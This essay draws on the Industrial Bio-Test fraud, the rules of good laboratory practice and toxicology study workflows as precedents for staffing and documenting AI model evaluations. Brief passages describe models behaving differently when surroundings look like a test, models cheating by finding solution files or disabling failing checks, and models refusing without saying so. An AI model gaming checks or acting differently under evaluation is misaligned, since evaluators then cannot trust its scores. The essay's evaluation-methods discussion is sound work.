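# Good laboratory practice and contract research organizations as precedents for standardized AI evaluation

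## What good laboratory practice and contract research organizations are

Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of rules for non-clinical safety studies, which use animals, plants, cells or chemical analysis, not human patients. The rules cover how a laboratory plans, performs, records, checks and reports a study, and how it archives the records. Governments rely on them because the company that wants to sell a drug, pesticide or food additive also supplies the evidence that the product is safe. This company, called the sponsor, often hires a contract research organization (CRO) to produce the evidence. CROs run safety studies or clinical trials for clients.

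Like contract research organizations, AI evaluators examine a product that a developer wants to release, and other people rely on their findings. AI evaluators have no shared rules as old or as detailed as good laboratory practice, so good laboratory practice is worth examining, starting with the laboratory whose fabricated results did much to bring it about.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

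Joseph Calandra, a professor at Northwestern University, founded Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) near Chicago in 1953. By the early 1970s it was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, put its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 percent of all tests conducted by private laboratories in the country. Both historians have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, so their claims about Monsanto's motives call for some care, but a criminal court reached much the same view of the laboratory itself as they did.

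In 1976, Adrian Gross, an investigator at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read an IBT rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen. He thought the results were unrealistic, so he went to inspect the laboratory. In the raw data, the original records from which a reader can reconstruct a report, he repeatedly found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which marked animals whose bodies had decomposed too badly to examine.

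Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified about the conditions behind that abbreviation. Wild rats got into the animal rooms, chewed the feet of the caged animals and bred with escaped laboratory rats until technicians could not tell which were which. Animal caretakers reported that live animals replaced dead ones without a note in the records. Smith said he watched his superior, Paul Wright, "make up numbers" for body weights missing from a study of PCBs (industrial insulating chemicals that Monsanto sold). A colleague had already complained in writing in 1972 that much of the data was fudged or carelessly collected.

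The client was involved too. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and returned there in 1972. In 1975, Rosner and Markowitz report, Calandra sent Monsanto a draft that described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra made the change. The altered sentence would have misled readers even if the animals and records had been impeccable, so this is a different failing from inventing a body weight. Two years later, a Monsanto vice president asked IBT's new president whether the problems in the long-term rodent studies amounted to fraud. The president answered that they included "extrapolation" and "faulty interpretations", and that he guessed this was fraud.

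A federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two others in May 1981. According to a court document in the ToxicDocs archive, the charges concerned the naproxen study, two cancer studies in mice for the chemical company Chemagro, and a study for Monsanto of TCC, an antibacterial agent that FDA had approved for soaps based on IBT's reports. According to the indictment, the TCC report gave the study's length as 24 months, although many of the animals had spent far less time in it, and the mortality tables hid how many had died. Judge Cudahy noted in the later appeal that the trial took six months and filled more than 17,000 pages of transcript. Calandra obtained a mistrial because he needed heart surgery. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates pesticides, reported that the other three were found guilty on October 21, 1983 (EPA, 1983).

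According to FDA slides from a 2017 Society of Toxicology webinar, the agency audited 867 IBT studies and invalidated 618 of them, or 71 percent, which is the figure most people quote. EPA's estimate was higher. *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (Common Dreams, 2017), an advocacy piece, cites the transcript of a meeting at which EPA accepted that over 80 percent of IBT's test results were invalid. *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (Christian Science Monitor, 1983) reports that EPA rejected all 801 tests on a group of 140 chemicals. This is hard to reconcile with the other counts, and 801 may have been the number of tests under review.

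None of these percentages measures how many studies were fabricated. According to a summary of the review program that appears to come from EPA, reviewers asked whether the raw data supported the final report, so a study failed if its records had vanished, as well as if somebody had made it up. EPA also counted a study as invalid if the pesticide's maker had chosen not to audit it, or had named a replacement and agreed to give up the old study. The 867 studies in FDA's audit are about 4 percent of the 22,000 that IBT ran, and presumably not a random sample. The counts do show that regulators could not rely on most of the IBT studies they reviewed, a problem that took years to fix. In July 1983, seven years after Gross's inspection, EPA was still giving the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to demonstrate the safety of their products or promise to do so.

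### The rules that followed

Histories of GLP tend to focus on IBT, which was the worst case that came to light but not the only one. EPA named the allegations against IBT as its reason for proposing the laboratory standards it issued in November 1983. FDA's rule has a slightly earlier origin. *Regulation of animal care and research*, an article on the final rule, traces it to a limited series of inspections in 1975, before Gross went to IBT. Inspectors found careless experiments, badly trained employees, data that nobody had reviewed, data that reports left out, and sponsors who had never checked the figures their contractors sent them. Congress gave FDA 600 new positions and $16 million to address these problems. FDA's own short history, *Part I – Background*, also refers to nonclinical laboratories in general, without singling any out.

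The FDA proposed its good laboratory practice rule in November 1976, issued the final version on December 22, 1978, and put it into effect in June 1979. The rule is Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58). According to the June 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, it still covers nonclinical studies that a company uses, or means to use, as evidence when it asks FDA for permission to research or sell a product.

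That scope excludes exploratory studies, screening studies and range-finding studies (short runs that help a scientist choose doses for the main experiment), according to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979), which answers some three hundred questions following the agency's briefings for industry in May 1979. The exemption depends on a study's purpose, not its technique. GLP does not apply when a company gives animals a single large dose to pick the most promising of several candidate drugs, but it does apply when the company runs the same test to show FDA that the chosen drug is safe. Companies must still submit range-finding studies to FDA with the application, labeled as preliminary.

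The rules were expensive. When asked about cost, FDA passed on an estimate from the president of one contractor. He said the cost of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and that GLP accounted for half of the increase. On those figures, GLP alone added some $85,000, more than the entire study had cost three years earlier. He had an interest in the answer, and FDA had made no estimate of its own. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) later proposed to clarify, amend or delete several provisions.

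The rules became international through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. A US-led expert group started from FDA's 1976 proposal, and the OECD's governing council adopted the resulting principles in 1981, together with an agreement that member countries would accept one another's data. A second group revised the principles in 1995 and 1996 to keep up with changes in safety testing. The council approved the revised text, OECD (1997), in November 1997 to replace the original.

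The definitions in the revised principles, which OECD (1998) published with a foreword on their history, supply most of the vocabulary of the field:

- The study director is the one individual responsible for the overall conduct of a study.
- The study plan, which US rules call the protocol, fixes the aims and the experimental design before work starts.
- Standard operating procedures (SOPs) are written instructions for the routine tasks that a study plan does not spell out, such as how to weigh a rat.
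- A deviation is an unintended departure from the plan. An intended change is an amendment.
- A quality assurance program checks compliance with the principles, using people who take no part in conducting the study.

### Conduct, method and validity

Good laboratory practice (GLP) is formally defined as a quality system for the organization and conditions of a study, and the OECD foreword calls it "a managerial concept". The definition does not cover scientific choices, such as how many rats a toxicologist should use or which organs to examine.

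Those instructions come from a test guideline, an agreed method for one kind of test, which specifies what the laboratory measures, in how many subjects and for how long. A laboratory must follow both the test guidelines and GLP before OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981) requires other countries to accept its study.

A study can comply with both good laboratory practice and its test guideline and still miss a danger. Suppose a laboratory feeds a substance to rats for two years exactly as the guideline prescribes, weighs every animal on schedule and archives every tissue slide. If the substance harms people through a process that rats lack, the study will not detect that harm. The report will be accurate and complete, but anyone who takes it as proof of safety in humans will be wrong. Careful record-keeping cannot establish method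 validity, which is whether a test can show what people use it to show.

Official uses of the word "validity" can be misleading. The OECD writes that GLP exists to promote the "quality and validity" of data, and EPA named the first stage of its IBT program "validation review", though this stage only checked the report against the raw data. Studies that passed went on to "evaluation review", where staff assessed whether they met EPA's guidelines. In a third stage, staff searched the rest of the chemical's file for gaps that new studies would have to fill. In practice, then, EPA checked the conduct of a study separately from its compliance with the guidelines. As the EPA summary describes the program, no stage examined whether the guideline tests themselves could detect the harms that mattered. Reviewers did not need to examine this, because so many studies failed the first stage. As a result,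 although the IBT affair was influential and taught regulators a great deal about laboratory misconduct, they learned very little from it about whether their standard tests were any good.

Good laboratory practice is often discussed alongside two related standards. Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for trials in humans. It covers planning, recording and oversight, and also requires protecting the participants. ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It concerns a laboratory's ability to perform particular methods more than how it conducts any single study.

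### What a contract research organization does

In toxicology, a CRO runs the study on the sponsor's substance and supplies the animals, rooms, technicians and pathologists. Technicians dose the animals, weigh them and record signs of illness, often every day for months. At the end, the staff kill and dissect the animals, and pathologists examine the tissue under a microscope. The study director then signs a report, which the sponsor sends to the regulator.

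In clinical trials, a CRO mostly gathers and checks data that other people generate, whereas a toxicology contractor mostly generates data itself. Doctors at hospitals and clinics, the trial's "sites", treat the patients and make the observations. The CRO does much of the other work, including recruiting sites, managing the database, collecting reports of side effects and running the statistics. It also employs monitors, who check how each site runs the trial and keeps its records.

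Attendance at the 1979 briefings gives a rough idea of who did laboratory safety work when GLP began. The audience came from some 149 sponsors' laboratories, 68 contractors, 19 universities and 10 government laboratories. Hiring a contractor did not relieve a sponsor of its duties. FDA told the audience that whoever submits the application is ultimately responsible for the quality and integrity of a study, and that a sponsor should make sure the contractor's staff, facilities, written procedures and quality assurance are adequate. The IBT files show why FDA insisted on this. Rosner and Markowitz report that when inspectors reviewed two more of IBT's studies for Monsanto in 1978, they found evidence that Monsanto had known of significant problems before it sent the results to the government.

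### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, often inside an isolated computer system with tools such as a command line, lets it work and scores the outcome. The transcript is the full record of what the model received, wrote and did in one run. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. Others examine conduct, such as whether it misleads the person who gave it the task. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run evaluations. So do independent research organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deceptive behavior. Developers also test their own models, and some companies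 sell testing as a service. An organization that tests a model it did not build is a third-party evaluator, regardless of who pays for the test.

Regulators wrote GLP for laboratory work with animals and chemicals, so applying it to AI relies on an analogy with obvious weaknesses. An evaluator can repeat a run a thousand times overnight, which no toxicologist can do with a two-year feeding study. A model may also behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. How much carries over depends on how laboratories in the older fields used junior staff for work that only a few senior scientists fully understood, how they kept results checkable by people who had not been present, and which hazards the agreed fixed tests missed.

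## Dividing a study between one responsible scientist and many technicians

The study director is responsible for an entire GLP study but may see little of the daily work in person. Much of the system of study plans, written procedures and deviation reports exists so that one person can answer for thousands of observations that other people made.

### The study director and the study plan

The laboratory's management appoints one study director for each study. OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999), written by a working group of inspectors and laboratory staff from ten countries, explains that there is only one because staff can receive conflicting instructions and carry out the plan badly when nobody is clearly in charge. The study director may delegate tasks but not the final responsibility. If part of the study takes place at another site, a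 scientist there, called the principal investigator, can supervise that part on the study director's behalf.

The American rules are similar. FDA's rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.58.33 Study director*, requires the study director to make sure that staff follow the approved protocol, use the animals it specifies, record and verify all the data, note unforeseen problems as they occur, comply with GLP and send everything to the archive at the end. EPA's parallel rule in the eCFR explicitly makes the study director responsible for interpreting the results as well as for the technical work.

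The study director usually designs the study too. Quality assurance staff check that the study plan contains everything GLP requires, and then the study director signs and dates it, which formally starts the study. Everyone who works on the study gets a copy. Before any work begins, the study director must confirm that management has committed enough staff, equipment and test material. To change the design later, the study director issues a numbered, signed amendment and sends it to everyone who received the plan, so technicians know which version to follow.

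Management approves the standard operating procedures and any revisions to them. In effect, the study director controls the design of one study, while management controls the procedures common to all the laboratory's studies.

### What technicians do in a 90-day rat study

A common study design gives an idea of how much work one study director oversees. OECD Test Guideline 408 is the agreed method for feeding or dosing rodents with a chemical for 90 days. The original dates from 1981. The current version, OECD's *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025), took effect in June 2025, with a correction that September. It normally requires at least three dose levels and an untreated or vehicle-only control group, with at least ten males and ten females in each. (The vehicle is the liquid that carries the chemical, such as water or oil.)

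Four groups of 20 make 80 rats, so observing each rat once a day for 90 days takes 7,200 general observations. The guideline requires much more than this. The counts below come from multiplying out its minimum frequencies, assuming all the rats survive to the end.

| Task | Minimum frequency | Approximate total for 80 rats |
|---|---|---|
| Check for illness or death | Twice a day | 14,400 |
| General clinical observation | Once a day | 7,200 |
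| Dose by stomach tube, if the laboratory uses this method | Once a day | 7,200 |
| Detailed examination outside the home cage | Once before dosing, then weekly | 1,100 |
| Weighing | Weekly | 1,000 |
| Thyroid-related hormone measurements | Three per rat, at the end | 240 |
| Full dissection | Once | 80 |
| Full microscopic examination | Control and top-dose rats only | 40 rats, or some 1,200 tissues |

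The daily tasks alone come to 320 a day, weekends included, although a technician could combine a general observation with one of the two checks for illness. A laboratory may also add at least ten rats to each of the control and top-dose groups and keep them alive after dosing stops, to see whether any damage heals.

People with no degree in toxicology can make most of these observations because the guideline lists the signs to look for, such as changes in the fur, unusual breathing, repetitive circling and walking backwards. OECD recommends that the laboratory define a scoring system for these signs, and that staff examine the rats at about the same time and in similar surroundings on each occasion. This makes scores given by different technicians in different weeks roughly comparable.

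The list of signs is open-ended, however, and FDA's rule requires accurate records of unanticipated responses. A technician who only ticked boxes would miss these, so the work takes skill even though it is routine. To notice odd behavior that isn't on the form, a technician has to know how rats normally behave, which usually takes time around them.

Consistency between groups matters even more than accuracy. Suppose technicians miss 1 percent of the signs of illness. If they miss them at random across all 80 rats, any difference between the groups becomes slightly harder to see. But if they check the top-dose rats more carefully because they know which cages those are in, they can create a difference that doesn't exist. The guideline requires laboratories to assign rats to groups at random, and the report must state whether the study used blinding, which means keeping observers from knowing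 which group each animal is in.

### Judgments that stay with scientists

Before the technicians start, the study director has to choose the doses, with only general advice from the guideline. The top dose should cause some toxicity but not death or severe suffering, and each lower dose is often best set at a half to a quarter of the one above it. If the top dose is too low, all 7,200 observations may show healthy rats and reveal little about what the chemical can do, however carefully the technicians work.

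Other decisions come at the end, when a pathologist reads the tissue. A technician can preserve, slice and stain a testis by following an SOP. The pathologist then has to look for missing layers of cells or sperm that the tissue has failed to release, while allowing for how normal tissue varies with the stage of sperm production. The ovaries and uterus also change with the reproductive cycle, so a healthy organ can look damaged to someone who ignores the timing. The guideline doesn't specify who should read the slides, but reading them clearly takes more than following a checklist.

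The study director receives the specialists' reports and draws the overall conclusions. One typical conclusion is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which the study found no harmful effect of treatment. To set it, somebody must decide which changes are harmful and which of them the chemical caused. Suppose two of the ten top-dose females have an unusual thyroid and none of the ten control females do. If two of the twenty rats would have had unusual thyroids anyway, random assignment would put both in the top-dose group 24 percent of the time (45 of the 190 possible pairings), so the difference alone doesn't show whether the chemical was responsible. OECD suggests comparing the control animals with earlier controls of the same strain in the same laboratory, which helps, but scientists still have to decide how much weight to give a small difference.

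A study director who is not a pathologist has to sign a report that depends on a reading of the thyroid, but can't check that reading as easily as a body weight. If a weight looks wrong, the director can ask a technician to weigh the rat again.

### How deviations reach the study director

With so many separate tasks, a study will nearly always have some deviations. Any staff member can record one. According to the OECD, the study director then has to acknowledge, explain and date it, approve any corrective action, consider whether to consult other scientists about its effect, and report it. FDA's rule also requires the study director to authorize any departure from SOPs and document it in the raw data.

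Test Guideline 408 shows why technicians shouldn't judge for themselves how a mistake affects a study. OECD recommends that staff withhold food overnight before taking the final blood samples, because feeding makes some values, especially glucose, more variable and can hide subtle effects. Suppose a technician mistakenly leaves food in only the top-dose group's cages. Those rats may then have higher glucose than the control group for reasons unrelated to the chemical. Staff can't repeat the test, because they take the blood just before or while killing the animals.

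The technician can record this mistake without understanding its consequences. The study director has to work out that the glucose comparison has lost most of its value, that the earlier body weights are fine, and that somebody should check whether a full stomach could have affected the liver results. If the technician decided that one night's food didn't matter and left it out of the record, the study director couldn't make that judgment, and a reader of the report would have no reason to doubt the glucose figures.

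The system relies on people reporting their own mistakes and on the person above them wanting to know. At Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a staff member complained in writing about bad data four years before FDA's inspector arrived. Reporting problems upward is of little use when the people at the top are fabricating data such as body weights, which is one reason GLP also requires independent quality assurance.

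Study directors are often busy or away. OECD concedes that in theory they could fulfil their duties only by being present for the whole study, which is not always feasible. It recommends that management name a replacement for a long absence. On returning, the study director must find out as soon as practicable whether anyone departed from GLP during the absence. The UK's medicines regulator, MHRA, advised laboratories in *GLP inspections metrics reflections* (2017) to spend a few minutes documenting each decision in full, since consistently poor explanations could make a study impossible to reconstruct.

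American inspections show that study directors do fail at this. In fiscal 2022, FDA cited laboratories ten times over the study director's duties, and three times for missing written procedures or failures to follow them. These counts don't show how common the problems are. RAPS's *CBER warns Massachusetts-based CRO over GLP issues* describes a warning letter that FDA sent to Toxikon, a contractor. In one study, most of the values for two measures of kidney function were wrong, and the wrong values had gone into the statistical analysis and the final report. FDA blamed the study director for failing to make sure that staff had recorded and verified the data accurately. Having one responsible person did not prevent the errors, but FDA knew whose job it had been to catch them.

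### Training records and staffing

Laboratories keep records of what each staff member has learned to do. A weak record is just a list of SOPs, each signed to show that the technician has read it, which demonstrates compliance more than skill. Technicians can't learn just by reading, for example, how to pass a dosing tube down a struggling rat's throat and into its stomach rather than its windpipe.

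On paper, FDA requires more than a signature. Staff must have the education, training and experience to perform their assigned functions, and FDA slides on inspection findings include laboratories where some staff did not. *FDA blasts California firm for multiple GLP issues involving nonclinical studies* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that an FDA warning letter cited inadequate training at Valley Biosystems, a California laboratory. The letter also criticized the firm for not following its own animal welfare procedures, so well-written SOPs wouldn't have been enough there either.

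OECD recommends that study directors gain practical experience under competent supervisors and spend periods of observation in each discipline that a study involves. Their training records should show how they have progressed and which types of study they are competent to direct. The same approach would make sense for technicians. Watching a new technician dose ten rats, or having two technicians score the same animals separately and comparing the results, would tell a supervisor far more about their competence than a signature would.

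There is little published evidence on staffing. OECD advises management to check a person's workload on the master schedule, the laboratory's list of its studies, before assigning them another study, but it sets no maximum. According to MHRA (2016), British inspectors use the same list to decide which studies to examine, based partly on how many studies each director has. They treat a heavy load as a sign of risk, but published figures for a normal load are hard to find. Neither OECD's guidance on study directors nor Test Guideline 408 sets a ratio of technicians to animals. OECD also expects some study directors to leave mid-study. The replacement then has to check, with help from quality assurance staff, whether the work so far has complied with GLP.

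Information on training time is also limited. WHO/TDR's *GLP Training Manual for Trainers*, from the World Health Organization's program on tropical diseases, describes a three-day course on the OECD principles. The course covers the rules, so its length doesn't show how long it takes to become good at handling or observing animals. Study directors take much longer to train. According to the British Toxicology Society's *Contract Research*, a toxicologist at a CRO usually starts after a science degree or postgraduate training and works in a supervisory role before becoming a study director.

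Clinical research has somewhat better workload data. Pharmaceutical Business Review describes a Tufts University center's survey of monitors at 18 drug companies and CROs, which measured how many trial protocols and sites each monitor handled per month. Applied Clinical Trials reports that monitors in Western Europe spent 45 percent fewer hours traveling than those in the United States. Managers can use these figures as benchmarks, but the figures don't show how many sites a monitor can cover before starting to miss errors. Data on study directors don't show the equivalent limit either, which is what an AI evaluator deciding how many junior staff to put under one researcher would most want to know.

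### Guidance for AI evaluators

AI evaluators now have some written procedures of their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has written *Best Practice*, a guidance document for third-party evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member, announced the document's completion in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), alongside a meeting of the group in Seoul. At the meeting, AISI presented its newly released Engineering Playbook, which it classes as an evaluation tool.

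The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an initial public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and refers readers to it for much of the detail. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers, and assumes the evaluator is using existing tests. Evaluators first define what they want to measure and choose suitable tests. They then design a protocol, try it on a small scale, run it in full, keep the logs and look for bugs.

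The Network defines the protocol as the full set of operational procedures used in an evaluation, including the choice of questions, the wording of prompts and the scoring. A toxicology laboratory would split these between a study plan, which the study director signs, and SOPs, which management approves. The Network makes no such split and doesn't specify who may change which procedures. However, its glossary describes preregistration, which is similar to an approved study plan. Evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they gain access to the model.

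A fixed plan is harder to follow in AI because evaluators have to experiment before they can measure anything. The same model can do much better or worse depending on how an evaluator words the task and how much reasoning the model is allowed. Capability elicitation is the process of adjusting these things to bring out abilities that would otherwise stay hidden. Since an evaluator who keeps adjusting can end up fitting the prompts to the particular questions in the test, the Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

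- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for improving the prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over and which alone produces the reported score.

With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final score. This protection makes the final score less precise. If the model gets 60 percent right and the questions are independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 7 percentage points on 50 questions, compared with 3.5 points on all 200. Somebody has to decide whether that is precise enough for the purpose, and a junior staff member following the rule might not notice the problem.

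Toxicology has a rough equivalent in range-finding studies, which also prepare for the main study. The Network is stricter in one respect, since evaluators should record every adjustment, including settings they later discarded, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### What junior evaluators could take on

The guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps; propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way; red-teaming, in which people probe a model for weaknesses; and studies of whether AI helps people perform a task better. These limits on scope do not establish that everything the guidance covers is suitable for junior staff, or that everything it excludes needs an expert.

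The Network chose automated evaluations because new third-party evaluators will probably run them first, and it excluded some other kinds partly because existing documents already cover them. It doesn't claim that automated evaluations are easier to delegate, and it adds that many of its practices also apply to agentic evaluations. AISI expects the Network's next guidance to pay particular attention to agentic capabilities, so the scope may soon expand to include some agentic tests, but that wouldn't mean they had become easier to delegate.

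Two of the Network's exclusions roughly match the division of labor in toxicology. Technicians don't invent test methods, which come from OECD's guidelines, and they don't draw a study's conclusions. The other exclusions match poorly, because the Network separates kinds of test, while a toxicology laboratory divides the steps within each test. A 90-day rat study includes work for a new technician and work for an experienced pathologist, and nearly any AI evaluation likewise includes work for both novices and experts.

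For example, choosing a test is within the Network's boundary and is difficult to do well. The evaluator has to judge whether a benchmark measures the ability in question, whether it is still hard enough to separate the best models, and whether the model may have seen the answers in training. The Network recommends drawing on subject matter expertise when a test is only indirectly related to what the evaluator wants to know. A junior evaluator could collect the facts about each benchmark, but someone more senior should probably choose the test.

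Agentic evaluations also include plenty of routine work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats them as a subset of automated evaluations. AISI made extensive use of tasks in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system, because software can score these automatically. Designing such a task takes expertise, but a junior engineer could plausibly start the runs, confirm that the computer system is working and check that it has saved the logs.

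Reading transcripts is the work most like a technician's daily routine. The Network recommends it for finding problems that an average score would hide, such as a model that misunderstood the instructions, gave its answer in the wrong format or refused to try without saying so. Evaluators should sort these failures into categories and track them across runs. They should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the solution file in its test environment or disabling a check it was failing.

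Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a junior evaluator reads the 30 failures and finds that 18 are refusals. Without the refusals, the model answered 70 of 82 correctly, or 85 percent. Which number to report depends on the evaluation's purpose. If the purpose is to measure how useful the model is to ordinary customers, a refusal is a failure and the score is 70 percent. If the purpose is to measure what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, 70 percent is probably too low, and even 85 percent is a guess because the model never attempted the questions it refused. The junior evaluator can find and count the refusals, much as the technician can record that the rats had food overnight, but the person responsible for the evaluation should decide what to do about them. AI evaluators would do well to name that person in advance, as GLP does.

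In toxicology, technicians perform 7,200 observations because a machine can't easily do so. In an automated AI evaluation, software sends the questions to the model and often uses a second language model to grade the answers. Because software already does much of the routine work, the work left for people is harder on average than routine laboratory tasks such as weighing rats. An AI evaluator will probably need fewer technicians per researcher than a toxicology laboratory does.

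Software that does routine work also needs checking. The Network advises evaluators to compare an automated judge's scores with human scores on a representative sample, and to do the same for tools that scan transcripts for cheating. This tests skill directly and is better evidence of it than a signature on an SOP. The Network sets no similar test for the people whose scores serve as the standard, but an evaluator could easily add one by having two people grade the same answers independently.

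Toxicologists and AI evaluators also both use a smaller first round of work to decide where to do more. In a 90-day study, the laboratory first examines tissue from the control and top-dose rats, then examines lower-dose rats only for the tissues where the top dose caused changes. AISI described a similar pilot scheme. Automated tests came first and took a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Concerning or surprising results led to a second round with manual work and some expert red-teaming, and sometimes to a third with full expert red-teaming, which could take several weeks.

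Toxicologists do this more safely. They start with the animals most likely to show harm, so if those look healthy, the others probably are too. AISI started with its weakest tests, and had low confidence that they showed the most a model could do. A model that did badly on them might have done much better with expert help, but no expert would have looked at it. AISI acknowledged the possibility of such false negatives as an open scientific question. This suggests that experienced evaluators should choose and tune the first round of tests even if junior staff then run them.

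Whether delegation would let evaluators do much more work depends on what limits their output. In an undated appeal for donations, METR called growing its team of researchers and engineers the "central constraint" on publishing more and better research. It said that part of its role is to assess AI companies' arguments about the safety of their models, and that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work for those companies, and must compete with their pay. Judging such arguments is interpretive work, and nothing in the toxicology precedent suggests that technicians could do it.

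Junior staff could still free some of these researchers' time. If a researcher spends 20 hours a week reading transcripts, and two junior evaluators can take this over with 5 hours of supervision, the researcher gains 15 hours. The researcher gains nothing if the junior evaluators miss so much that the researcher has to read everything again. An organization could measure how much they miss with fairly little effort, by giving researchers and junior evaluators the same few hundred transcripts and comparing what they flag.

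## Keeping records from which an outsider can rebuild the result

A study director can answer for thousands of observations by other people only if someone can later check what those people saw. GLP's rules on records are therefore meant to let an outsider reconstruct the study from what its staff recorded. EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), the US rules for pesticide studies, define raw data to include worksheets, photographs, dictated notes, instrument printouts and exact copies of these.

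### What GLP demands of a record

Under these rules, technicians must record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and date and initial each entry the same day. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. Recording data directly matters because if a technician jots weights on scrap paper, copies them out later and throws the scrap away, nobody can trace a copying error.

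Similar rules apply when staff enter data into a computer. The system must identify the person responsible for each entry, and any later change must keep the old value visible and record the reason, the date and the name of whoever made it. An audit trail is an automatic log of such changes. OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), which contains the international principles, also requires the laboratory to validate its computer systems. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* uses the acronym ALCOA for the qualities data should have: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. It includes audit trails among the records to archive, since a table of final values doesn't show earlier changes.

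The laboratory then archives the raw data, the protocol, the final report and most specimens. One named person is responsible for the archive, only authorized staff may enter it, and an index makes the contents easy to find. EPA also requires the laboratory to keep correspondence about how to interpret the data. That would cover a request like Monsanto's to Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories to drop the words "slightly tumorigenic". If the laboratory closes, its records go to the sponsor's archive.

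American agencies differ on how long laboratories must keep all this. EPA lists several periods and requires the longest. For an approved pesticide, that means at least as long as the sponsor holds the permit, and at least five years after it submitted the results. FDA's rule, in its 2001 edition, also lists several periods but requires only the shortest, and one of them ends two years after the agency approves the product. That rule by itself would allow a laboratory to discard the raw data behind a drug that doctors go on prescribing for decades.

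Weights and tissue slides are of little use if nobody knows what the animals received. The laboratory or sponsor must document the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch before using it, and test whether the substance is stable. If the substance is mixed into feed, someone must check that the mixture is uniform and measure its concentration. For any study longer than four weeks, the laboratory also keeps a reserve sample of each batch, which can be analyzed later if anyone doubts what the animals were given. Because samples decay, the laboratory has to keep them only as long as they can still be evaluated.

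### From a number in the report to a rat

Suppose a 90-day study has ten females in the top-dose group, and the final report gives their mean weight in week six as 212 grams. An outsider with access to the archive could trace that number like this:

1. The report describes the calculations and gives the location of the raw data. The archive's index leads to the weighing sheet for that week.
2. Nine of the ten rats on the sheet average 215 grams, but rat 74 weighed only 187. The technician first wrote 217, then crossed it out, wrote "misread display", and added initials and a date.
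3. The initials lead to the technician's training record. The maintenance log for the balance gives the date of its last calibration.
4. The number 74 matches the rat's ear tag, the card on its cage and the labels on its preserved tissue. Its weights in weeks five and seven show whether 187 is plausible.
5. The dosing records identify the batch of the substance, which leads to the purity analysis and the reserve sample.

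If 217 was right, the group's mean was 215 grams, not 212. The outsider can consider this only because the technician left the first figure readable. The records don't prove that anybody weighed the rat, since a dishonest laboratory can fabricate a set of signed sheets. But inventing weights, tissue and feed records that agree is much more work than inventing a mean.

### The chlorpyrifos study

In 1998 a contract laboratory reported on whether chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, harms the developing brain. The laboratory had given pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, from the sixth day of pregnancy until eleven days after birth, and compared their pups with a control group. It concluded that the low and middle doses had no effect on the pups' brains or behavior. Pups in the high-dose group had smaller brains, but the laboratory attributed this to undernourishment,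 because that dose had made the mothers ill.

Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) reopened the question twenty years later in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*. They started from summary figures in a journal article from 2000, in which the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, appeared smaller in young females at every dose. They then used freedom of information law to obtain the full study report and the report of a 2015 study, sponsored by the same producer, of a related insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl. With the raw measurements, they could run calculations that the laboratory had not reported.

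In their main analysis, Mie and colleagues divided the height of each pup's cerebellum by the weight of its brain. At the low and middle doses, this ratio was 8 to 11 percent lower than in the control group in both sexes, with six animals per sex in each group. At the high dose, the height was 9 to 14 percent lower, but brain weight had fallen by a similar proportion, so the ratio barely changed. Mie and colleagues concluded that chlorpyrifos had affected the cerebellum at every dose, and that a general loss of brain weight hid this effect in the ratio at the high dose.

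Height divided by weight is a slightly awkward measure, because weight depends on all three dimensions. A brain that lost 10 percent of its weight but kept its shape would lose only about 3.5 percent of its height. Allowing for this, the cerebellum at the high dose shrank proportionally more than the brain as a whole, which fits the conclusion of Mie and colleagues. This result doesn't rule out undernourishment, which could shrink some regions more than others.

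They also criticized the laboratory's ability to detect harm. A positive control tests a substance known to be harmful, to show that the staff and equipment can detect an effect. The laboratory had used lead nitrate and found no effect on behavior, although it is well established that lead can harm the developing brain.

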